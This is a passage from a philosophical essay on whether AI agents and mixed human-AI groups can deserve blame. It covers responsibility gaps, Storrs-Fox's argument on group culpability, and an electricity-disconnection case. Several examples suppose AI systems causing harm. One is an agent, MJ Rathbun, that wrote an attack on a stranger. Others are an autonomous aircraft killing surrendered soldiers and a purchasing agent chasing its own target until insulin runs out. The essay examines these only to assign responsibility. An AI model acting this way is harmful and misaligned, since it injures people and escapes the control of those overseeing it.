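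*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, a 2021 article, points out that people judge one another by behaviour, and argues that some robots could in principle pass the same test. There is some reason to ask for stronger evidence from a machine. A colleague's apology is decent evidence of regret because colleagues are built much like the people they apologise to, but a model has learned from millions of human apologies and could produce a good one whether or not it regretted anything. A more informative test would be whether the model acts on its moral judgements in unfamiliar situations, especially when ignoring them would finish the task sooner.

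### Punishing something that cannot suffer

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in a 2007 article on killer robots that holding someone responsible requires at least the conceptual possibility of rewarding and punishing them. In Hakli and Mäkelä's summary, he reasons that a robot cannot suffer, so nothing anyone does to it would be a punishment, and it makes little sense to hold it responsible.

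Courtenage replies that a company experiences nothing when it pays a fine, yet people punish companies. He uses the same example against the broader claim that responsibility requires consciousness, since the practice of blaming companies suggests that it does not. Being conscious is also not enough for responsibility, since young children and people with dementia are conscious but usually not blamed.

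The comparison with companies is weaker than it looks. When a company is fined, shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, so the fine does cause the suffering that Sparrow asks for, though in people rather than in the company itself. The company also changes its behaviour to avoid another fine. Taking money from an AI agent's account would have neither effect unless the agent cared about the money, and an agent that did care might be deterred without suffering. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest against retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer. It is much weaker against the kind of blame that Altehenger and colleagues describe, because someone can think a driver is ruthless and also think that nobody ever deserves punishment.

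### Building a moral agent

List tentatively defends the view that an AI system could be responsible in its own right if engineers built it to be a moral agent as well as a goal-directed one. He concludes that regulators should permit certain systems only if they function as moral agents, or if an arrangement is in place that transfers liability for what they do to someone else. These are systems that make high-stakes decisions or move freely in uncontrolled surroundings, such as driverless cars, drones, and some medical and financial software. A robotic floor cleaner or an automated train in a tunnel raises no new problem of this kind.

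The fallback determines who pays, but not who deserves blame. Courtenage objects to the main proposal because it relies on observable behaviour, which does not reveal whether an agent has been manipulated. List could answer by adding a condition about the system's past. Developers can keep records of how they trained a model, so its history may be easier to inspect than that of a brainwashed person.

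A conflict with Hakli and Mäkelä is harder to avoid, because the engineers would be installing the robot's moral character, and Hakli and Mäkelä think that an installed character is not the robot's own. Gudmunsen likewise thinks that artificial agents are not normally both autonomous and responsive to moral reasons. Regulators may not need to care whether a driverless car deserves credit or blame. A car that reliably stops for people is worth having either way, and it would be strange to let cars evolve their own values on public roads just so that they could deserve blame.

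### What blaming an AI would involve

People can respond to an AI agent's misconduct by criticising it, correcting it, retraining the model or withdrawing it from use. Altehenger and colleagues identify three purposes that blame can serve even when its target is a machine: protesting against what happened, showing which norms the critic stands by, and starting a conversation about the conduct, if necessary with other people. These benefits might justify blaming an AI that did not deserve it, but the blame would still be unfitting, in the way that laughing at an unfunny joke is.

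Criticism is the closest of the four to ordinary blame, because it gives the agent a reason and leaves it to respond. A criticised agent may do better for the rest of the session, and for longer if it saves the lesson in its files. Retraining changes the model without persuading it of anything, which is uncomfortably close to what the dean did to Beth. If Beth's new values are not her own, a retrained model deserves little credit for behaving better. Withdrawal protects people, but so does recalling a car with bad brakes, which involves no blame of the car. It can also be unclear what to blame. MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, so the model that apologised may not have been the one that wrote the attack.

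An AI system's guilt would not by itself make anyone else less guilty, however people assign blame in experiments, because blame does not come in a fixed amount, as Blomberg and Hindriks argue. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* goes further and places responsibility only with those who design AI systems and those who delegate to them. That conclusion is premature if the arguments against AI blameworthiness are as uncertain as they seem, but the people involved have the same duties whether or not an AI system can deserve blame. To use an example from *Instrumental Robots*, someone who sends an armed robot to fight, knowing that nobody can predict how it will carry out the task, is reckless even if the robot can be blamed too.

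An operator who took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the harm deserves less blame, whether or not the agent is just a machine. If a nightclub manager hires a doorman with a long record of violence and the doorman beats up a customer, the doorman is guilty, but his guilt does not reduce the manager's blame.

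## When a mixed group deserves blame as a group

An AI agent may lack the moral understanding that blame requires, but a company that uses one still has people in it. Storrs-Fox (2024) asks in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible* whether their presence is enough to make the company blameworthy.

Storrs-Fox starts from a scandal that involved no AI. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients despite a significant, known risk of infection. In May 2024 an inquiry's final report found that the British state had also covered this up. The prime minister and the chief executive of NHS England apologised on behalf of the state and the health service. Storrs-Fox sides with the philosophers who think that institutions like these can be guilty in addition to the people in them. He doubts that this will automatically remain true once AI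 agents replace engineers, managers and quality inspectors.

### From moral grasp to human roles

A dog that dirties the carpet is annoying but not guilty, because dogs cannot grasp moral matters. Storrs-Fox thinks that Boeing, which deceived the American aviation regulator about its 737 MAX 8 planes, is more like a person than a dog. Its staff can see that cutting corners was wrong, and the company can act on that insight, for instance by hiring more experienced safety inspectors. His argument about mixed groups runs as follows:

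1. An agent is culpable (blameworthy) for an act only if it had the capacity to bring moral grasp to bear on that act.
2. Present and near-future AI agents have no moral grasp.
3. A group has moral grasp only through its members.
4. So a mixed group is culpable for an act only if humans had a suitable part in producing it.

A company that starts using AI agents still has moral understanding through its remaining people, but it may lose the ability to apply that understanding to particular acts. This could happen if the company has a thoughtful board but its AI purchasing agent never consults the board. Storrs-Fox concludes that mixed groups may often not be culpable, however badly they behave, and he urges regulators and corporate leaders to put humans in the right places.

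Storrs-Fox deferred the question of which places are the right ones to a later post. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), a conference programme, lists his talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?", and he has a paper on group agency and AI under review. If the premises are true, they give some guidance about which roles matter.

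### Companies that disable their own conscience

A drunk driver may be incapable of moral understanding when he crashes, but he is to blame because he got drunk knowing that he would drive. De Haan (2022), in *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, points out that collective agents such as companies can also cause their own moral incapacity. A company that removes every human from its safety checks to save money would be an example. If this incapacity exempts collective agents from responsibility, it reopens the gaps that corporate responsibility was supposed to close.

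Premise 1 is therefore too strict if it concerns only the moment of the act. It should allow a company to be culpable for a harm today because the company could have used its moral grasp last year, when it decided to do without inspectors. This change covers only harms that the company could have foreseen when it made that decision. It also doesn't cover a firm that AI agents have run since its first day, because that firm never had any moral grasp. Any blame would have to go to its founders.

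Groups that regularly do wrong because of how they are structured are a more direct counterexample, since they can seem blameworthy even though they may never have had the capacity that Storrs-Fox requires. Piovarchy discusses the objection that accounts of group blame would always excuse such groups. He defends an attributionist theory, on which blame depends on the attitudes that an agent's conduct expresses. Someone who accepts such a theory can blame a mixed group for its indifference without asking whether a human could have intervened. But they still have to explain why a company's indifference counts against it when a wolf's does not. The natural explanation is that companies usually contain people who know better, which makes blame depend on moral grasp again.

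### Where a group's moral grasp could come from

The claim that AI agents lack moral grasp is the premise most likely to go out of date, and Storrs-Fox limits it to current and near-future systems. List already allows that engineers might one day build an artificial moral agent. Even an AI that could never deserve blame might supply the moral understanding a group needs. Suppose the dean's brainwashers had left Beth's understanding of right and wrong intact. She may not be responsible for her new values, but she could sit on an ethics committee and notice that a proposal was cruel. If Hakli and Mäkelä are right that a robot's engineered history excuses it, a robot could be in the same position. So the arguments that AI systems are not blameworthy support premise 2 only when they concern what the systems understand.

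The claim that a group can grasp moral considerations only through its members needs more support than Storrs-Fox gives it. He says a group can do this through its members just as Boeing builds planes through its members. But Boeing also builds planes with machines, so the comparison shows only that members are *one* way for a group to grasp something.

A group might also be responsible because it has a structured way of making decisions that responds to reasons, as in a family of theories Piovarchy describes. For example, a hospital trust might use one AI agent to judge whether a treatment is likely to hurt the patient, a second to check whether the patient has consented, and a third to look for a gentler alternative. A rule blocks any treatment that is harmful, unwanted and avoidable. The trust then responds to a moral consideration, even if none of the agents understands why it matters.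 A group could plausibly also reach a moral verdict that none of its members holds, since the medical panel discussed earlier could approve a device that two of its three members would have rejected.

Responding to a moral consideration does not require grasping it. A guide dog can learn to disobey an order to cross in front of a car, but this doesn't show that it understands the value of human life. The hospital's rule works for the cases considered by the people who wrote it, but it also allows treatment when a patient consents only because a relative has threatened her. Somebody has to recognize that this consent is worthless. A procedure would have a better claim to moral grasp if it could detect such failures and revise itself for the right reasons. At present, it would need people or unusually good AI agents to detect them. Some critics also hold that groups cannot be responsible because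 they cannot feel the relevant emotions, an objection that Piovarchy traces to Thompson. If moral grasp requires feeling, procedures will never have it, and the human members become even more important.

An AI member can also contribute moral information that it does not understand. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, imagine Riku, who very much wants to notice when he has upset someone but often fails because he cannot read other people's emotions. He gets a smart helmet that detects emotions from faces, movements and tone of voice. The helmet understands nothing about kindness, but Riku does, and once he learns to use its information when he deliberates, he becomes responsible for his behaviour in situations where he previously was not.

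The humans in a mixed group don't need to review everything themselves. An AI agent that reads ten thousand complaints and passes the three that describe injuries to a human may help the company recognize more of what matters morally. If the agent instead passes them to another AI agent that uses them only to estimate costs, the information never reaches anyone who can appreciate its moral significance.

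Technology can also take away moral capacity. Telakivi and colleagues describe Jari, whose memory device sometimes gives him vivid memories of events that never happened, until he bases his moral decisions on falsehoods, and Reko, whose digital assistant takes over his schedule and messages until the choices are no longer really his. Managers who see their company only through AI summaries could likewise base decisions on falsehoods or stop making choices that are really their own.

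### One disconnection, decided three ways

Suppose an electricity company disconnects households that have not paid. One customer uses an oxygen machine at home. His daughter has reported this on the company's telephone line, and there is a note in his file. The company cuts him off anyway, and he ends up in hospital.

In one version, an AI agent ranks the overdue accounts and gives its reasons, and three managers meet each week to decide. If the AI's summary mentions the oxygen machine and the managers approve the disconnection, the company is clearly culpable on Storrs-Fox's argument, because the people who made the decision understood what was at stake. The AI's advice hardly affects the company's culpability.

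If the summary leaves the note out, the vital fact stays in the company's files and doesn't reach the managers, who could understand its moral importance. The company is still to blame if the managers could have asked for medical notes and had reason to. No single manager may have been very careless, since each could reasonably think that someone else had checked, so the fault naturally belongs to the company.

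If the managers have accepted every recommendation for two years, they may have become like Reko, or the recommendations may have been good. The company can't tell which from the rate of agreement, but it could find out by slipping a few indefensible recommendations into the list and seeing whether the managers refuse them.

In another version, the AI agent decides on disconnections, and a supervisor can veto any of them before five o'clock. She receives 400 decisions a day, which leaves 72 seconds for each over eight hours. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, she can read 48 of them, or 12%, before she signs the list at the end of the day.

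The supervisor's signature adds very little. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of responsibility for civilian harm in military teams of people and AI, sets three requirements for blaming an individual. The person must know the situation in which they are deciding, be able to intervene, and have autonomy over the decision. The supervisor can intervene, but she knows almost nothing about most of the households, and her autonomy is doubtful if her boss complains whenever she slows the process down. A company that relies on her for its moral understanding therefore has little of it to apply to the man with the oxygen machine.

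However, Storrs-Fox's condition concerns a specific act, and the supervisor could have opened any one file, including this one, although she could not have opened them all. In one sense, then, the company could have brought moral grasp to bear on this disconnection. The capacity need not be perfect, since Storrs-Fox argues elsewhere that no agent is infallibly able to do anything. But she had no way to know that this was the file to open, and it seems wrong to credit the company with a capacity that it could have exercised only by luck. If the AI marked files with medical notes and only twenty a day had the mark, the same supervisor with the same hours would give the company a real capacity to stop. Most of the company's guilt in the original version probably comes from an earlier decision, made by people with time to think, to give one person 400 cases a day.

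In the third version, the managers write a policy and the AI agent applies it without anyone reviewing individual cases. If the policy is to disconnect every account ninety days overdue, with no exceptions, the managers could easily have foreseen that some customers would depend on electricity for their health. They applied their moral understanding to this kind of case when they wrote the rule, or should have. The company is therefore as culpable as if the managers had signed the disconnection order themselves.

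Suppose instead that the policy exempts anyone "medically at risk", and the agent decides that this requires a doctor's letter. Nobody told it this, and in testing it had accepted notes from relatives. A human clerk with the same policy might have made the same mistake, but she might also have seen the word "oxygen" and phoned to check. By replacing her, the company has removed one of the points at which moral grasp could affect the decision, without changing its policy. On Storrs-Fox's argument, the company may then not be culpable for the disconnection itself. It can still be culpable for putting no person in the clerk's place, if it had reason to expect that the agent would sometimes misread the exemption. As experience with AI agents accumulates, it gets harder for a company to claim that it had no such reason.

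These cases suggest that a human has a suitable part when they get the relevant facts in time, understand why those facts matter, and could stop the act by objecting. Writing the policy can be enough, but only for results its writers could have foreseen.

### Blaming the people instead

Storrs-Fox argues that blaming the group matters even when individuals can be blamed, because the individuals may deserve far less blame than the wrong warrants. Many people involved in the blood scandal contributed only a little, worked under pressure or understood only part of the situation. The inquiry nevertheless described the wrongdoing as "systemic" and "collective", and Storrs-Fox thinks only the British state was *fully* culpable for what happened.

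This reply is open to objection if it assumes that the total blame must match the harm, an assumption Blomberg and Hindriks reject. A hundred small, excusable mistakes could cause a catastrophe for which nobody, including the state, deserves severe blame. Storrs-Fox therefore needs a reason to think that severe blame is appropriate. The cover-up provides one, because an institution that hides what it has done shows something worse than a run of small errors. Without such evidence, the harm alone would make a weaker case for severe blame.

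AI may also weaken the reply by concentrating control. If one manager and a set of AI agents replace forty clerks, the manager's policy determines thousands of decisions, and her share of the responsibility may be larger than any clerk's was. But she will know much less about each case than the clerks did, so she may have a better excuse.

Another suggestion is to treat the human members as a separate group agent and blame that. Storrs-Fox replies that the humans might not form a group agent, and compares them to a company's left-handed staff. The left-handers have no goals or actions as a group, because they coordinate only as part of the whole workforce. Replacing all the right-handed staff with AI agents would not turn the left-handers into a group agent. The mixed company might therefore be the only group agent that anyone can blame.

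The example works well for humans scattered through an organisation, such as a nurse and an accountant on different floors, but less well if the humans who remain after automation are at the top. A board of directors meets, votes and keeps minutes, so it may already be a group agent. Storrs-Fox claims only that *many* possible mixed groups would contain no human-only group agent, so he can accept this exception. It is still awkward for him, because putting humans in the right places, as he advises, will often mean having them confer and decide together. A company that follows his advice is therefore more likely to contain a human group that critics can blame instead of the mixed group.

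He could respond that the company, not the board, disconnected the customer, using its own money, records and equipment, and that the company can compensate the customer and change how it works. That is a good reason to hold the company to account, but less clearly a reason to think that it deserves blame *in addition to* its board.

### Hakli and Mäkelä against hybrid collectives

Storrs-Fox thinks that a mixed group can be guilty if its humans are in the right places. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that a mixed group cannot be guilty. One view they reject, which they associate with the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser, is that people and machines can form a hybrid collective agent in which each machine carries some responsibility for its part. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible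 either. They think robots cannot be moral agents because of how robots acquire their values.

Their reply is plausible whatever one thinks about the history of robots. Something must have the relevant capacities to some degree before it can bear any share of the responsibility, and causing part of the harm is not enough. A ten-year-old may be partly responsible for a fire because she partly understands what fire does, but a landslide that causes half the damage to a village bears no responsibility for it.

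Even if the machines in a mixed group deserve no share of the blame, the group as a whole still might. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) argue that a group does not govern itself in the way that responsibility requires, and that it would be unfair to blame it in its own right. On their account, people create a group for a purpose of their own, which becomes the core of the group's values, and they choose the procedure by which it makes decisions. Even when the group decides something that none of its members favours, it does so because the members wanted a group that works that way. If this is true of a group of fully responsible people, adding members whose values come from engineers is unlikely to make the group responsible.

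The 2016 argument does not fully apply to mixed groups, though. It rests on the assumption that the human members control everything the group does, and so bear the ultimate responsibility for it. When the electricity company's AI agent misreads the exemption, the company acts through a member that no human is controlling at that moment. Assigning the responsibility to the members may then leave it with no one who can bear it. This makes the argument's conclusion harder to accept for mixed groups than for human groups, but it does not make the company responsible.

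The conclusion also depends on treating a group's history as a reason not to blame it. *Group Responsibility and Historicism* (Collins and de Haan, 2023) gives four examples of morally responsible organised groups that challenge existing versions of the view that responsibility requires the right kind of history. People who are sure that the NHS was to blame have some reason to distrust any theory that excuses it because of how its founders designed it. Mäkelä himself, writing with Tuomela, defended the responsibility of well-functioning we-mode groups, although that defence relied heavily on the members' free acceptance of the group's aims.

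Storrs-Fox can accept that an AI member bears no responsibility, because his argument requires moral understanding only from the humans. Hakli and Mäkelä disagree with him about whether the group itself can be blameworthy when its human members have that understanding. If Storrs-Fox is right, a regulator can make a company blameworthy by changing who sees which information and who can intervene. Hakli and Mäkelä's view implies that such changes might prevent harm but could never make the company itself blameworthy.

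Their conclusion still allows people to use AI in their moral thinking. Both of them helped write the paper about Riku, who counts as responsible *with* his helmet. Telakivi and colleagues distinguish such an extended agent, a person with a device that does not act on its own, from a collective agent made up of a person and another agent. The electricity company's managers might count as extended agents when they only use the AI's rankings, but this description no longer fits once the AI starts disconnecting people by itself.

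### Filling gaps without shielding managers

Storrs-Fox thinks mixed groups could help when an AI agent does something for which, it seems, nobody can reasonably be held responsible. If the agent acts as a member of a group, its action is also the group's, and he believes the group can be responsible for it. He infers that there will often be reason to require, as far as possible, that AI agents act only as members of mixed groups. MJ Rathbun, an agent running on an anonymous person's machine, would not have met that requirement.

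The research project *Hybrid Agency and Moral Responsibility* at Aarhus University is developing a similar idea. Its example is a medical AI that alters its own algorithm and as a result overlooks a dangerous tumour, although neither the doctor nor the developer made a mistake. The project's hypothesis is that hybrid agents are responsible for the actions of their AI members much as companies are responsible for those of their employees.

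Storrs-Fox's own premises limit how many responsibility gaps the proposal can fill. If no human in the hospital could have known that the algorithm had changed, the hospital could not apply its moral understanding to the missed diagnosis, so it was not culpable, even if the algorithm counts as a member. If someone should have been reviewing such changes, the hospital may be culpable, but then there is probably also a person who failed to arrange the review. The proposal is most useful when the organisation as a whole had the facts and the moral understanding but no individual had enough of both to deserve much blame. One example is the electricity company whose AI had the medical note while its managers had the power to decide.

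The comparison with employees is imperfect too. When a nurse ignores an alarm, the hospital may answer for her, but she can also be blamed. There is no comparable person to blame when an AI ignores one. An employer's duty to pay for its staff's mistakes is also only a form of liability, and the Aarhus project itself warns that demanding compensation can be unjust if the party that pays is not morally responsible in a deeper sense.

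Being able to blame a group may also protect the people who run it. After the inquiry reported, the leader of the opposition said that "collectively, we failed" the victims, which is much easier to say than "I failed them". If the electricity company can be guilty, its managers have an incentive to register every AI agent as a member, let the company apologise and pay the fine with its shareholders' money. List and others hold that a group's responsibility exists alongside that of its members and does not replace it, so in theory this should not excuse the managers. In practice, an angry public may stop looking for other culprits once it has one. *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?*, a 2023 article in the *Journal of Law and Society*, raises the related institutional question of whether accountability for combinations of humans and algorithms should be centralised or distributed.

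Requiring humans in particular roles could make it easier to find the people responsible, since each role would have a named holder. But it could also protect managers from blame in a different way. The supervisor with 72 seconds per household would be named on every list, without the people who gave her 400 cases a day. *Bad, mad, and cooked* argues that judgements about an individual must take into account the organisation's duties and the conditions in which the person had to decide. By that standard, the supervisor deserves little blame for what happened to the man with the oxygen machine, and the managers who designed her job deserve much more.

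## Whether harm by a mixed team can leave no one to blame

The electricity company's managers were easy to blame, because they had given the supervisor an impossible workload. In other cases it looks as if everyone took reasonable care and only the AI system went wrong. Some philosophers think such harms leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but nobody deserves it.

### Ruling out the suspects

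People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its user. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, illustrates this with a candle. If a man burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions (even unwritten ones, as with candles) tell users what a device will do and so give them control over it. Matthias argues that this division no longer works when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory.

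He imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground, records how difficult each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. Its operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. A machine that learns by trial and error will make some mistakes however well people build it.

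*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to weapons. In its example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the aircraft may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome. Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the programmers unless they were negligent, since an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor controlled. The commanding officer sent the aircraft into battle but did not choose the target. Sparrow also rules out blaming the aircraft, because people cannot punish something that cannot suffer.

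The argument works by elimination:

1. People are to blame for a harm only if they could foresee and control the act that caused it.
2. The developers could not foresee this act.
3. The operator and the deployer did not control it.
4. The machine cannot deserve blame.
5. So nobody deserves blame.

There is a responsibility gap only if blame also seems called for. Few people would want to blame anyone for a rover in a hole, but the bombing would be a war crime if a human pilot had carried it out, so Sparrow has the better example. He concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because someone must be answerable for every death in a war. Matthias thinks that society cannot do without learning machines and must find new ways to assign responsibility for them. He mostly treats moral responsibility and liability together.

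### Releasing something unpredictable

The premise about foresight and control is the weak one. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry forest cannot predict which trees will burn, but is to blame for the damage because anyone could have foreseen a fire. It is enough for blame that a person could foresee the kind of harm and controlled whether the dangerous activity started. Developers control whether they release a system, and operators control whether they run it and what they let it do.

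Matthias comes close to accepting this. He says in a footnote that the makers of a learning lift might be responsible for *selling* it without adequate warnings, but calls this a different point. Selling the lift is a different act from stranding a passenger, but it may be the act the passenger should complain about. Matthias also dismisses statistics, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly guarantees nothing about any one of them. But the statistics are what matters to a company deciding whether to sell thousands of lifts. Suppose that 50,000 people each run an AI agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a stranger in any month. No operator has much reason to expect an attack, but a developer who knows these figures should expect about five a month.

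Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place. He thinks an autonomous weapon is different because the weapon itself makes a choice between the order and the deaths. Blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. But adult children can be blamed in their parents' place because they are responsible agents, which the weapon is not.

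Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers fits better, but it counts against his argument. He says that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Most people would blame the commander who armed the children, and would think worse of him for using them.

Sparrow could reply that the commander is guilty of sending children to fight but not of each killing, which he neither ordered nor could predict. Whether this leaves any blame unassigned depends on whether bad results add to blame. Someone who blames a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian more than one who gets home safely can blame the commander for the killings too. Someone who thinks both drivers are equally guilty will say the commander deserved his full share of blame as soon as he sent the children out.

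Unpredictability sometimes excuses people. Matthias describes a program used to detect lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. A patient who is wrongly told she has cancer is harmed. But if the clinic has no better way to diagnose people and warns them about false alarms, it is hard to see why anyone should deserve blame.

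The gap argument faces a dilemma. If the risk was unreasonable, whoever knowingly took it is to blame. If it was reasonable, the harm looks like an accident, and blame no longer seems called for.

### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue in *Artificial agents* that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent has done, but it is impossible to blame any human for it. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and in their view there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, so the idea of a gap contradicts itself.

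This argument proves less than it seems to. If the artificial agent is a moral agent, people can blame it, and both halves of the definition are true. *Responsibility gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) also avoids the contradiction by defining a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories let people attribute and how much people robustly intuit that they should attribute. Such intuitions can easily be impossible to satisfy. The important question is whether they are right.

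Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a better argument. They think people see gaps partly from asking how much blame a human adult would have deserved for the same act, as Sparrow does with the bombing. A young child would be a fairer comparison. If a four-year-old finds a loaded gun and shoots someone, nobody thinks the blame an adult would have deserved is missing. People ask who left the gun there. That person is *indirectly* to blame, and so is anyone who sets up an AI system to do harm in the hope of escaping blame.

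In their view, the real problem is a control gap, where an agent's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap because drinking makes the risk to others unacceptable, but a sober, careful driver who has an accident because the sun dazzles her does not. The standard can be stricter for a machine than for a person. A machine can also have a control gap for years without hurting anyone. Its designers, manufacturers and regulators have a duty to close the gap. They can make the machine a moral agent, give its operators meaningful control, build in safety barriers, or restrict where it may work.

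This changes the question from who is to blame after an accident to who should have prevented it. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks go too far in saying that a control gap in an artificial agent will always be due to a failure by the people behind it. A model might have a dangerous flaw that no known test could reveal. They could answer that nobody should release a system that people cannot test properly. That seems right for a weapon or a surgical robot, but too strict for a program that suggests recipes. If such a program did something terrible for a reason nobody could have discovered, there might be a control gap that was nobody's fault.

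### Too many people to blame, or too few

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, thinks that the supposed responsibility gap reduces to either the problem of many hands or the question of whether a collective can be responsible in its own right, depending on what kind of agency AI has. A natural elaboration is that if an AI system is only a product of human choices, its behaviour results from the small contributions of many people. If it is more than that, it may belong to a larger agent made up of people and machines.

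Treating these cases as a problem of many hands is persuasive for large organisations. A mistake by a hospital's AI agent may involve programmers, buyers, managers and doctors, much as the Therac-25 accidents did. But calling the harm a problem of many hands does not show that anyone is to blame for it. Each person may have a good excuse, and Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group can be blamed only if its human members played a suitable part in the act. The description also fits badly when one person runs one agent at home, because few people are closely involved and there may be no group.

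Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks too many people are responsible. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and walk away. He owes the parents an acknowledgement and an explanation, even if he can say little more than that he did his best. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. People are answerable for any harm they caused, or helped to cause, and had an obligation to guard against. Unlike legal strict liability, this involves no punishment and no duty to pay.

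Kiener applies this to a self-driving car. Carol designed its software to speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both owe the victims an answer, and so may testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Kiener sees a dilemma, because nobody can hold all these people answerable in practice, and picking out only a few would be arbitrary.

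The choice need not be quite so arbitrary, since Kiener allows that victims may approach the most responsible people first. A more serious difficulty is that people can be answerable without being blameworthy. Kiener agrees with Matthias that Carol and Dan do not deserve blame if they took every reasonable precaution. But he thinks no one would still need to blame them once they had given a proper answer.

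Sparrow says that the families of the soldiers killed in his bombing example are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The officer who sent the aircraft can acknowledge the deaths and explain why he sent it, but he cannot give his reasons for killing those particular men, because he had none. This might leave the families dissatisfied, but it doesn't show that he deserves more blame than his decision warrants.

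Other critics doubt that blame can be traced through a large network of people and AI systems. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, point out that such networks can behave in ways nobody could understand by studying each member separately. As a result, there may be no individual who had the knowledge and control that blame usually requires. The accounts of collective responsibility they consider require members to know they belong to the collective, intend the outcome together and contribute to it, but a network can cause a disaster without meeting these conditions.

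Lyreskog and colleagues therefore propose asking what the members owe each other and how they should improve the network. This is useful for preventing future harm, but it gives little help to someone who wants to know who wronged them. The network may also fit the older accounts better than Lyreskog and colleagues suggest. List and Pettit's group agents do not need members who all intend the outcome together. And a person who connects fifty AI agents without knowing how they will behave as a group is at least aware of not knowing, which may be enough to make connecting them reckless.

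### Harms that no member is responsible for

Some harms seem to leave no one to blame even when every member of the group is an ordinary adult. Braham and van Hees use game theory to study such cases in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They call an outcome a "void" if several people produce it and none of them is responsible for it, whether or not the group is. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she has the necessary agency (including the ability to tell right from wrong), her conduct contributed to the outcome, and she could have done something less likely to contribute to it.

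Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. They might meet at the station or at a café, and each thinks the other equally likely to choose either. One goes to the station and the other to the café. Neither could have improved the odds, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

Braham and van Hees are less convinced that the discursive dilemma produces responsibility voids in committees. Members who opposed the result could have tried to block it by voting insincerely against one of the premises, so a void appears only if doing so would have been wrong.

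They also prove that avoiding voids can fragment responsibility, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, a hiring committee considers two theorists, Ben and Alice, and an econometrician, Charlie. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chair breaks by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for hiring a theorist but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie. Only the chair is responsible for hiring Ben in particular. According to the theorem, a procedure with at least three possible outcomes can rule out both voids and fragmentation only if it has a dictator, someone who can force any outcome alone.

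Fragmentation matters more if one member is an AI agent that cannot deserve blame. Suppose the agent is the chair and Ben turns out to be a terrible choice. The other members are responsible for the same features as before, but none of them is responsible for hiring Ben. Asking the AI to take its share of the blame achieves nothing, and adding that share to theirs would be unfair because they voted for someone else.

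It makes more sense to ask who gave the AI the casting vote. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, that person is responsible only if another arrangement would have made such a bad appointment less likely. Whoever chose the AI is therefore responsible if it was a worse judge than the available professors. If it was the best judge available, perhaps nobody is responsible, in which case the appointment was an accident.

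The philosopher Hein Duijf adds that it matters whether members reason as individuals or as a team. He argues that there are no responsibility voids when they reason as individuals. If they are right to compete, they are not a group that can be responsible for the result, so there is no group responsibility to divide among them. If they should have cooperated, the members who failed to do so are to blame.

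Team members who cooperate can still cause harm for which no one is to blame if they are uncertain about the world or about each other. As an example of uncertainty about the world, two people must agree before a researcher gets a permanent post, and one of them wrongly doubts her work. He is to blame if he read her papers carelessly, but perhaps not if he had good grounds for his mistake. Members are uncertain about each other when, for example, a footballer passes to the left while her teammate runs to the right, and neither has any reason to prefer one side. Teams can often prevent this second kind of failure by agreeing on a rule in advance.

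Replacing one member with an AI agent changes these verdicts. If the agent misjudges the researcher, there is no point asking whether it was careless, but we can ask whether the people who gave it a vote had good reason to trust its judgement. If a robot footballer runs the wrong way, its owners could probably have given it a rule about which side to choose. So the failure that excuses two human players may not excuse the people who set up the robot.

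Duijf's guarantee for members who reason as individuals also becomes less secure. Suppose a pharmacist and an AI agent both order medicines for a hospital, and the agent pursues its own spending target until the hospital runs out of insulin. A human colleague who did this would be to blame for not cooperating. If the agent cannot deserve blame, the blame must fall on whoever gave it the target or failed to watch it. If none of them could have known what it would do, there may be a void, which Duijf says cannot happen. Duijf and Van De Putte proved that some ways of voting on separate criteria exclude voids, for example if meeting an additional criterion can never turn an approval into a refusal. An AI member could undermine that protection too if only its votes changed the outcome.

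### Telling a gap from an accident

Three questions help to tell a true responsibility gap from cases that only resemble one:

1. Could missing evidence, such as the logs or the original instructions, reveal someone at fault? If so, it is too early to call the case a gap.
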